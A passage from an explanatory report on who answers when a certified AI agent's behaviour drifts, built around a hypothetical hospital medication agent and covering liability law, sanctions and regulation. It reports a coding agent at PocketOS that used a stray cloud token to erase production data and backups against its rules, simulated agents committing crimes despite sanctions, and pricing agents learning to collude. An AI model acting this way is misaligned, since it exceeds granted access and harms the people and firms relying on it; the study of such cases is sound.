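After the agent passes a test, the hospital can restore its role in stages. The agent could first run without showing the pharmacists its output, then show its flags on one ward after they have made their decisions, and return to its former role only after several weeks without an alarm. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* recommends a similar progression. It warns that success in a simulation supports only some claims about live work, and that evidence for one kind of task does not justify authority over another. It also suggests a waiting period between changes, so that an agent near the limit does not gain and lose authority every few days. Its tests covered only a cut in authority followed by a recovery, so they provide no evidence about gradual promotion.

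A successful retest in July does not change what happened to a patient in May, when a different model was running and somebody may have ignored an alarm. The retest could count against the supplier if the correction turns out to have been quick and cheap. Before installing the corrected version, the hospital should make sure someone keeps a copy of the faulty model, along with its prompt, notes and logs, because investigators may need to run it again. The restored agent should also get a new certificate with a new start date, so that the period without a valid certification stays on the record.

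## Finding who answers for the change

The medication agent can return to use after passing a retest in July, but someone still has to answer for the extra dangerous combination it missed each day in the spring.

Suppose the provider that sold the agent to the hospital rents the foundation model from a second company, the model supplier. In April the supplier released a new version, and the provider moved the agent to it without telling the hospital.

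### Four questions about a change

An investigator can start by asking who caused the change, who could have noticed it, who could have stopped the agent, and who held the evidence. Whoever caused the change has to explain why they made it and what they tested first. A person who could have noticed it may have to answer for a delay, but only if they had the information and a duty to look at it. A person counts as able to stop the agent only if they had both the authority and the technical means to do so. Whoever held the evidence should produce it, and in a dispute over compensation, a missing log should count against the party that had agreed to keep it.

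The table gives the usual answers for each of the five sources of change.

| Source of change | Model supplier | Provider | Deployer | Supervising professional | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer edits the prompt, tools or settings | Usually no part | Could have blocked risky edits | Caused it; could have tested first; holds the change log | Could notice odd results, if told of the edit | Could notice at the next review |
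| Foundation model is updated | Caused it; could have given notice; holds the old version | Caused it too, if it chose to switch; could have tested first | Could notice through scheduled tests; could restrict the agent | Sees single errors, seldom a rate | Could have required notice and a retest |
| Memory accumulates | Usually no part | Designed the memory; could have limited it | Could notice through tests; could clear the notes; often holds them | May have shaped the notes by dismissing warnings | Could have tested the agent with months of notes |
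| Surroundings change | Usually no part | Could have stated the conditions of use; has to monitor | Often caused it; could notice first; holds the data on its cases | Often meets the new cases first | Could have limited the approval to tested conditions |
| An outsider manipulates the inputs | Could have made the model harder to fool | Could have restricted what outside text can trigger | Could have limited access; holds the access logs | Could refuse an odd action, if it needed approval | Could have tested known attacks |

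A contract or the facts can change these starting points. If the hospital had asked for the newest model as soon as it came out, it would have helped cause the update. A single employee may also make an edit without permission, as happened at the investment firm Two Sigma, and the employer then has to explain why its controls allowed it.

The last question is often the hardest to answer in practice. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports on a three-day workshop where 30 experts discussed such problems. One was that a supervisor may see only the agent's final output when the error happened earlier, in a tool call whose log another company may control. Who should monitor an agent for drift and who may suspend its approval were left as research questions. A hospital can't wait for the research, so it should name those people in the certificate and in its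 contracts.

### The claim that nobody is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some machines an inquiry of this kind must fail. We hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour when they can predict and control it. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters, so its makers cannot predict it, even in principle, and its operator cannot predict it either. On this argument, nobody has enough control to be responsible, and society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which it cannot justly blame anyone.

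Medsker and Virmani (2026) give a more practical version of the argument in *The accountability vacuum*. They identify three causes: no single party controls every step leading to a harm, agents act faster than people can intervene, and legal rules written for sequential human decisions do not fit the ways these systems fail.

Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without a prompt at each step. Kantian philosophers use the word for a being that can adopt moral principles and act on them, which no current AI system can do. A company that blames a failure on its agent's autonomy relies on the second meaning and draws attention away from the people who designed the training, set the permissions and approved the deployment.

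*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident from April 2026 that is a good test of the reply. A programming agent at PocketOS, a small software company, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. It found a token for the company's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to erase the production database and the backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it.

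Nobody chose the deletion, but somebody had left a token where the agent could find it, and that token could delete production data. The cloud platform did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were stored too close to the original data. People made these choices long before the nine-second deletion began, and an investigator can trace each of them.

Matthias is right that nobody can predict every act of a learning system, but his conclusion also assumes that control requires such prediction, which is doubtful. The provider could have measured how many combinations the new model would miss, even though it could not have known which ones. The law has also dealt with unpredictable agents before. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a proposal from a group at Harvard to classify AI agents the way medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability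 falls on whoever controls the agent.

However, tracing a harm to human choices does not prove that any of those choices was wrong. Suppose the provider tested the new model on 2,000 well-chosen cases, found a 2% miss rate and told the hospital, and the hospital's own test gave the same result. If the agent then missed a very rare combination and a patient was injured, everyone could account for what they did and nobody would deserve a penalty. The best remedy for this gap in blame is a compensation rule that does not depend on fault.

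### Blame at the point of use

In practice, there is at least as much danger of blaming the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

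Much management guidance now recommends naming one person as the owner of each agent. SmarterArticles objects that this person may be an employee who signed off on a system they did not design, could not fully inspect and had little power to stop. The article also cites an interview study in which workers in healthcare, finance and management had to explain and defend decisions an AI system had made. The study had only 16 participants, too few to show how common this is.

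Jenkins and colleagues offer a useful test of whether a supervisor was able to supervise. The person needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. The hospital's ward pharmacists had the power and authority to reject any prescription, but they did not have the miss rate and could not have worked it out from their daily work, so it would be unfair to hold them accountable for failing to notice the update.

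The chief pharmacist, as the agent's named owner, is in a different position, because the alarms go to that office. Ownership is a reason to ask the chief pharmacist for an explanation, but not evidence of a fault. If the hospital's managers had refused to pay for the quarterly tests, for example, they would have to give the explanation instead.

### Companies that blame their software

Companies have already tried to pass responsibility to the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that gave the correct rule, which was that he could not. A British Columbia small claims tribunal wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal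 rejected the suggestion and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. It did not hold the airline liable for every mistake a chatbot might make. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is a helpful precedent for cases of changed behaviour, because care over accuracy naturally includes checking that an answer that was right in January is still right in June.

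*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that its actions bind a company as an employee's would. It also reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. A provider might try a similar defence against the hospital, arguing that a pharmacist checks every prescription. That defence would be somewhat stronger, because pharmacists are professionals whose job is to check.

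British regulators take much the same view as Schneier. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) is a joint statement of 30 October by the UK regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. It covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which members of the public use for their own errands, and how the four regulators will work together as use grows. On 16 November they followed it with a letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026) setting out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

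One of the four, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), is more specific. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, it tells businesses that they are responsible for what an agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) repeated that the usual consumer rules apply. These rules protect consumers, so they would not settle a dispute between the hospital and its provider.

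Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, compared AI agents to tools at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, quotes him as saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Hennis (2026) reports in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that Ferguson added that where companies had described systems escaping human control, the audit trails later showed the systems carrying out instructions. He did not ask for new laws.

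Comparing an agent to an employee or to a tool stops a company from blaming the agent, but the two comparisons give different answers when behaviour changes without an order. An employer generally answers for an employee's mistakes at work, whether or not it asked for them. Ferguson places responsibility for a tool with whoever gave the instruction, but nobody instructed the medication agent to miss more combinations. The PocketOS case raises a similar difficulty for his account, since the agent acted against its written rules. Brinsa considers access as well as instructions, and treats the developer, the deployer and the user as each controlling part of what the agent can do. For drift, control over monitoring should be considered too.

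Brinsa also points out that Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his record suggests that he would apply them narrowly. In 2024 Ferguson dissented from a case against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, because he did not think a company should be liable merely because customers could use its product to deceive. Criminal law may be narrower still. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a US Senate subcommittee that American hacking law applies only when a person has accessed a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody meant it to enter, a prosecutor may be unable to prove the offence.

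### Compensation without proof of fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers cases where a patient is injured even though nobody intended harm, or perhaps even did anything wrong. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

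The Directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect or that the law requires. Missing one combination would not by itself make the medication agent defective, since nobody can expect it to catch them all. A miss rate twice what the provider advertised would be much stronger evidence of a defect.

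Several of its rules deal directly with products that change after sale:

- **Learning.** In judging a defect, a court has to consider the effect of any ability to go on learning. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.
- **Updates.** A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A product stays within its control for as long as it can supply updates.
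- **Modification by others.** Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer.

The preamble's sentence on learning almost directly answers Matthias. It treats unpredictability as a reason to hold the maker liable, since the maker chose to sell an unpredictable product. The rule on missing updates also counteracts the AI Act's incentive to leave a declining system alone, because a provider that does so may have to compensate the people the system harms.

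If the hospital, without the provider's consent, gave the agent a tool for altering prescriptions, the hospital would probably become the manufacturer of the modified agent. It would then be liable to a patient injured by the new tool, even if the hospital was not at fault.

Patients rarely have access to test results and logs, so the Directive makes it easier for them to obtain evidence and prove their case. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose relevant evidence it has, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively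 difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The model supplier may also be liable, as a component manufacturer, if the model was itself defective and made the agent defective. The supplier could reply that a general-purpose model is not defective merely because it is mediocre at pharmacology, and that the provider should have tested it for that use. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in legal liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. In Europe, the component rule partly closes the gap for model developers.

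The Directive also covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work, so the hospital could not use it to recover the cost of extra pharmacists. In one of Hennis's examples, an agent wrongly merges two customer records and destroys a sales history, and the Directive does not apply because the data belonged to a business.

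For such losses, and for claims against a careless deployer, a claimant has to rely on a contract or on national fault rules. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make these claims easier, with court-ordered disclosure and a presumption that a proven fault had caused the AI system's output, but the Commission has since withdrawn it. A patient who blames the hospital may therefore face a harder case than one who blames the provider, even if the hospital did more to cause the injury.

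### The certifier in the PIP case

Courts have spent years considering what a certifier owes when a product changes but its certificate stays in force. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, needed approval of its quality system under EU law from a "notified body", an independent organisation that a government authorises to assess products. It chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. PIP then filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel named in its documents, and hid this from the inspectors. The certificate remained in force until French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women already had the implants.

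Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Its inspectors had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. They never examined its business records or ordered tests of the implants. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15) in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that the certification procedure exists partly to protect patients, but it left to national law whether a patient could claim damages from a careless certifier.

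National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that in 2015. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, set the reversal aside in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeal court, which found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland argued, correctly, that PIP had deceived it, but the French courts did not accept this as a complete defence.

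The case closely parallels that of an AI agent whose behaviour no longer matches its certificate. An important difference is that PIP's managers knew about the silicone and concealed it. An AI provider may update a model in good faith, or not know that its model supplier has done so, so there may be no deception for a certifier to find.

An AI certifier should therefore have a duty to check for changes at set intervals, even when nothing looks suspicious. EU rules for medical devices now require notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years, but that is far too infrequent for a model that can change overnight. Many software checks also take little time or money. A certifier can compare version records in minutes, and it can monitor a model's first-word probabilities for cents a year where the model supplier makes them available. A certifier that skipped such checks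 would have a weaker excuse than an inspector who had to travel to a factory and cut open implants.

The rule in *Schmitt* on suspicious evidence should apply in full. If the hospital reported a 4% miss rate to an outside certifier, and the certifier left the certificate in place without questioning the provider, the certifier should answer for the misses that followed. A certifier that tested the agent properly in January, stated the limits of the approval and was not told about the update has done nothing wrong.

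### The medication agent from April to June

Suppose the agent passed its quarterly test on 15 April and the provider installed the new model on 20 April. On 20 May the sequential test raised an alarm, but the chief pharmacist changed nothing. On 14 June a full retest found 80 misses in 2,000 cases, and the hospital restricted the agent. At one extra miss a day, the agent missed about 30 more combinations than expected before the alarm and about 25 more between the alarm and the restriction.

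The provider answers for the whole period. It chose to switch models, could have tested the new one on drug combinations first, and could have told the hospital. Its silence is much worse if it ran that test and saw the 4% than if it ran no test. The model supplier has less to explain if it announced the new version and kept the old one available. If it had changed the model under the same name without telling anyone, it would be the main cause, and the provider would have to explain why it built a medical product on a model it could not keep unchanged. The hospital and its patients could still hold the provider accountable first.

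Before 20 May the hospital had little to answer for, because it had run its tests on time and had received no notice. After that date it had evidence, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. Keeping the agent running was defensible, because on the earlier assumptions switching it off would have let through more dangerous combinations. Leaving the pharmacists' routine unchanged is harder to defend. If the pharmacists had decided on each prescription before seeing the agent's flags, then on the same assumptions 5 of the 1,250 dangerous combinations prescribed in those 25 days would have reached patients, instead of 25.

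But this arrangement needs much more of the pharmacists' time. If the chief pharmacist asked for more staff and the managers refused, the managers should answer for most of the difference. If the chief pharmacist never asked, or never opened the alarm, the responsibility stays with the chief pharmacist. The decision record from May should show which happened.

A claim by one injured patient raises a further problem. Suppose a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin was also prescribed ibuprofen in late May, the agent and the pharmacist both missed the danger, and the patient had a serious bleed. The January model missed some combinations too, so the patient has to show that the update made the difference. If the new model misses everything the old one missed and as many again, the share of its misses that the update caused is

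(0.04 − 0.02) / 0.04 = 50%

Civil courts commonly ask whether something is more likely than not, and 50% falls just short. The uncertainty in June's measurement means the figure could be anywhere from 38% to 60%. It would also be higher if the new model caught some combinations that the old one missed, because more of its own misses would then be new.

Running both versions on that patient's prescription would give a much better answer than the averages. Since a model's output can vary, the investigator should run each version perhaps 100 times. If the January model flags the combination in 97 runs and the new one in 12, the update very probably caused the miss. The pharmacist's failure to catch the combination would not reduce what the provider owes the patient under the Product Liability Directive, though the provider might be able to recover part of the sum from the hospital.

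That test is possible only if somebody kept the January model. The presumption against a manufacturer who withholds evidence applies only to evidence the manufacturer has, so a provider that had deleted the old version in the ordinary course of business might avoid the presumption. The patient would then have to persuade the court that proof had become excessively difficult.

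## Choosing a sanction and whom to apply it to

The inquiry into the medication agent found that the provider switched models without notice, that nobody acted on an alarm for 25 days, and that a patient may have been injured. The right response to each finding depends on the aim. A sanction can contain harm, compensate the people who suffered it, deter others from the same conduct, or express blame. A sanction that serves one of these aims may not serve another. For example, restricting the agent protects future patients but does not compensate anyone already injured. That requires a payment, which would not stop the agent from running.

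### What a sanction on the agent can do

Sanctioning an agent is most useful for containing harm. Once the hospital removes an agent's access to a tool, the agent can't use it, even if it has no record of the decision. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, points out that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may retain nothing about an earlier sanction. Johnson concludes that sanctions on such agents must work as access controls. The paper's proposed rules for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge treat malfunctioning agents differently from hostile ones, which is the right distinction for drift. But Johnson's simulation of 100 agents never triggered the sanctions, so it gives no evidence of how well they work.

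An agent can pay compensation only if somebody has set money aside for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance, modelled on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that capped the owner's liability. A deposit would help most when nobody can find the agent's owner. The hospital, however, knows who sold it the medication agent, and a cap on liability would leave an injured patient to bear any loss above it.

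Whether a penalty can deter an agent depends on when it applies. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a simulation in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high. Adding a penalty for above-average prices to the learning process reduced collusion sharply, almost to zero at the largest penalties. But a penalty during training produces a different agent, which needs testing again. If training penalized the medication agent heavily for misses and lightly for false alarms, it might learn to flag nearly every prescription, and pharmacists would stop reading the flags.

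Leibo and colleagues cite the view that punishing a machine could satisfy people's need for justice after a harm. This is a reason for caution, because a hospital that publicly "dismissed" its agent might satisfy a patient's family while the managers who had refused to pay for testing kept their jobs.

Sanctions on agents are also easy to evade. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer whose "Model A" is under sanction could deploy a barely altered "Model A.1" with a clean reputation. The sanction should name the owner as well as the agent, and should cover any version the owner offers for the same task until one passes the retest.

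### The agent that received 54 of 57 sanctions

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested whether punishment changes how agents behave. They built a simulated town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model but with different character profiles. Each agent took one turn per game hour and chose from 39 tools, four of which were crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Punching or intimidating another agent raised the offender's Influence, a score that determined its wages. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction.

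One study compared punishing AI agents for crimes with preventing the crimes, using software that refused every attempt to use a crime tool. Over five runs of three game days each, the agents committed 191 crimes when nobody enforced the rules and none under prevention. Under punishment, they committed 267 when proof depended on witnesses and 260 when it came from a signed record of every action. This was a poor test of punishment, because agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime and few did.

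The researchers therefore did ten more runs, of two game days each, in which agents could report from anywhere. In five of them, agents had the same chance of proving a report as in police figures from New South Wales, and they proved 42% of their reports. In the other five, the signed record proved 92% of reports, and the remaining reports matched no crime. There were 154 crimes with the weaker proof and 118 with the stronger.

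One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of these 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Agents that reoffended after a sanction did so within a median of one game hour, or a single turn. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as further conflict. The sanctions did not change that instruction. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes with the weaker proof and 11 with the stronger, so the prospect of certain proof may have deterred some of them. Their prompts also stated how likely proof was, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the proof from the effect of being told about it.

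The sanction was also too small. By the researchers' rough calculation, an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of Influence and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so even if every report were proven, the expected loss was about 69 points, less than the gain. To outweigh the gain, the sanction would have had to exceed about 242 points (80/0.33) with certain proof, or about 500 with witness proof. The experiment does not show that a larger sanction would have failed. It might well have failed with Anchor, since removing the effects of Influence in the earlier study did not clearly change the amount of crime.

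The study used one model, short runs and one dominant offender whose profile rewarded conflict. All three researchers helped design the record system they were testing, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. They also cite *Law in Silico*, an experiment in which simulated agents committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment. Some agents may therefore respond to sanctions, but the study's narrower finding, that an agent may ignore a penalty if its instructions favour the offence, is plausible. The medication agent's problem is different, because it has no instruction to miss drug interactions and a penalty would not teach it to recognise them.

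Sanctions on agents can still contain harm and may also alert the people in charge. Under prevention in the comparison study, the software blocked 37 attempted crimes, 36 of them Anchor's, and no crime took place. The experiments did not test whether sanctions would alert anyone. An operator who saw one agent collect 54 sanctions would probably read its profile and rewrite it, but nobody in the simulated town had that job. In a real organisation, a notice of every sanction should go to someone who can change the agent.

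Whoever runs the sanction system needs checking too. In a final study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and had one of them host the system dishonestly. The host accepted all 55 of its own false reports and sanctioned innocent agents from the other two. The researchers scripted the cheating as an operator's work, so no sanction on an agent could have corrected it.

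### How large a penalty on a firm must be

A firm can compare the cost of monitoring with the cost of being caught without it. Suppose it saves an amount c by not monitoring its agent, the chance of detection is p, and the penalty is F. On average it expects to pay pF. Skipping the monitoring is profitable if c is greater than pF, so to deter the firm the penalty must satisfy

F > c / p

If the firm saves $2 million and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than $20 million to deter it. A $5 million penalty might look severe, but the firm would expect to pay $500,000, a quarter of what it saved.

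The rule assumes that the firm estimates its chance of being caught correctly and cares only about the average result. Other losses also count towards the total, so if detection would cost the firm $8 million in compensation and lost customers, a penalty of just over $12 million would be enough. But c has to include the savings from every year in which the firm did no monitoring.

Raising the chance of detection is often better than raising the penalty. At 50%, a penalty of just over $4 million would deter the same firm. An authority can achieve this by inspecting firms' test records instead of waiting for an injury, since a missing test is visible whether or not the agent has drifted. (The US Securities and Exchange Commission already penalises trading firms for missing controls.)

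The rule fails when a firm cannot pay the fine. A small provider with $5 million in assets can lose no more than that, so if the chance of detection is 10%, even the largest fine would deter only violations that save it up to $500,000. Regulators could require such a firm to have insurance or pay a deposit before it sells an agent for dangerous work. Insurance ensures that victims receive money, but it weakens deterrence unless the insurer charges more to firms that don't monitor their agents. Authorities can also suspend the firm's product or penalise the managers who made the decision, since neither measure depends on the firm's assets.

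### When penalties discourage monitoring

Heavy penalties may also discourage firms from looking for drift, because a firm that finds it creates evidence against itself. Suppose half of all agents of a certain kind drift in a given year. If a firm doesn't monitor, outsiders discover 20% of cases, so its chance of a penalty is 10%. If it monitors, it finds and corrects every case, but its records raise the authority's chance of learning about each case to 30%. Monitoring costs $2 million, and the penalty for drift is $40 million, twice the minimum from the formula.

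| What the firm does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Does not monitor | 0.5 × 0.2 × $40m = $4m |
| Monitors and keeps quiet | $2m + 0.5 × 0.3 × $40m = $8m |
| Monitors, discloses and pays the full penalty | $2m + 0.5 × $40m = $22m |
| Monitors, discloses and pays half | $2m + 0.5 × $20m = $12m |
| Monitors, discloses and pays 5% | $2m + 0.5 × $2m = $3m |

On these invented figures, the objection is correct, and a larger penalty would make matters worse. Reducing the penalty when the firm discloses promptly solves the problem only if the reduction exceeds 90%. If the penalty were only halved, the firm would still do better by not monitoring.

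A separate penalty for failing to monitor would make the discount easier to set. If the authority inspected a quarter of firms each year and fined those with missing tests $10 million, the expected cost of not monitoring would rise from $4 million to $6.5 million, and a discount of 80% would be enough.

Competition law provides some evidence that firms respond to such offers. Idowu and colleagues report that the truck maker MAN avoided a European fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel, while other members received smaller reductions depending on when and how much they cooperated. A cartel member has to hurry because another member may confess first, but an AI provider may be the only party that knows about a drop in accuracy. The authority would therefore need to set a deadline, such as three days after the provider's own test finds the problem. The discount should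 not reduce compensation, and a firm that repeatedly discloses the same fault without fixing it should lose the discount.

### Corrections and fines under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act separates correcting a system from punishing a firm. Under Article 79, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order the firm to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The firm has at most 15 working days to comply, and it must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. If the firm fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

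Article 82 covers a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must require the firm to remove the risk, and again the correction must cover every affected system in the EU. This could apply to the medication agent if its provider successfully argued that catching 96% of dangerous combinations was accurate enough to comply. The authority would not have to prove that the agent was non-compliant before ordering a correction.

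Article 99 governs fines, and Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces it as amended in July 2026. A provider or deployer that breaches its main duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two, and the amendments extended this to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps. Member states decide how far public bodies, which would include many hospitals, can be fined.

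These limits are low for hidden breaches. To deter a firm that saves €2 million and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed €20 million, which is possible only if the firm's turnover is above about €667 million. For a small provider with a turnover of €40 million, the maximum fine is €1.2 million, less than the €2 million saved. The limit protects small firms from ruin, but authorities will therefore have to rely on inspections and the power to withdraw a product.

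Authorities setting a fine must consider, where appropriate, the losses the firm avoided, whether it reported the breach itself, how far it cooperated, and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. The avoided losses correspond to c in the formula, and self-reporting corresponds to the discount for disclosure. But the Act sets no particular discount, so a provider deciding whether to report a problem cannot tell whether reporting would reduce its fine by 20% or 95%.

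The limit for giving an authority misleading information is also lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A large firm that expects a €15 million fine if it tells the truth might pay €22.5 million in total if it lies and the authority finds out. On those figures alone, the firm is better off on average lying if the chance of discovery is below two-thirds. Penalties for concealment should be higher than those for the fault concealed, because every other penalty depends on detection and concealment makes detection less likely.

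One of the July amendments would help with the medication agent. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Breaching this duty can now lead to a fine, so once the duties apply, a model supplier could no longer treat notice of updates as optional.

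### Sanctions in the Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is a useful comparison because its drafters expected an approved machine to stop meeting the standard. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally, without anyone monitoring it, in the places and circumstances for which it is approved. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually expected to be its maker or software developer, that has general responsibility for keeping it to that standard. The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing, which partly addresses the problem of firms that cannot pay.

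The government may suspend or withdraw the authorisation if a vehicle no longer meets the self-driving test, commits a traffic infraction or fails another requirement. If it only suspects one of these, it may suspend the authorisation while it investigates. That suspension must end when the investigation does, unless the government needs more time to take further action. In urgent cases, the Act's first schedule allows the government to skip the usual procedure.

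A separate chapter on civil sanctions covers the firm. A compliance notice requires it to take steps to prevent the failure from happening again, a redress notice requires it to put right or compensate for a loss, and a monetary penalty can grow daily while a failure continues. Regulations may tie the maximum penalty to the firm's turnover. These three sanctions closely match the aims of containing harm, compensating people and deterring firms. A firm commits an offence if it withholds information the government has formally required or supplies false information, and regulations may require it to nominate a person responsible for the information it gives.

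If a vehicle no longer meets the self-driving test, the government has grounds for suspension, but it can impose a monetary penalty only if the firm failed a requirement or the vehicle committed a traffic infraction. For an infraction, the government does not have to prove that the firm was at fault, so a careful firm could in principle pay a penalty for an unforeseeable error. The government does not have to impose the penalty, however, and it should probably take the firm's care into account.

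The sanctions are untested. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) lists the main regulations and the rules on monetary penalties among the legislation still to come.

### Cruise and Waymo

American regulators have already dealt with self-driving cars that behaved unsafely after approval. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the dragging. Cruise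 disputed that account.

The later penalties were for what Cruise had told officials. It agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, because its reports had left out the dragging. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. The three penalties total about $2.1 million. General Motors had by then spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and it stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month. The fines alone would have been a weak deterrent. Losing its permits must have cost Cruise far more, since it could no longer run its driverless service in California.

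Some of Waymo's driverless cars passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo installed a correction by 17 November and recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December. A recall of this kind is a formal correction and carries no fine, and Waymo kept its permits.

Waymo's record is better on disclosure, but it doesn't show that a voluntary correction is enough. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 illegal passes of school buses, five of them in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off, but the company continued. A restriction limited to those times would have cost Waymo little compared with a full suspension, and it would have protected children until independent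 tests showed that the correction worked. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry.

The two cases differ too much to show how much Waymo gained from being more open. Cruise's car seriously worsened a woman's injuries, while nobody had reported an injury from Waymo's school-bus incidents at the time of the recall. The cases do support treating the machine's fault separately from the company's honesty. An honest company may still need a restriction, and a company that hides a fault deserves a penalty even after it has fixed the software.

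### Drift without fault

A provider may test and monitor its agent properly and report a decline as soon as tests reveal it. The case for restricting the agent is still as strong as if the provider had been careless, because patients face the same danger. Article 82 and the British rule on vehicles that no longer meet the test both allow restrictions without fault.

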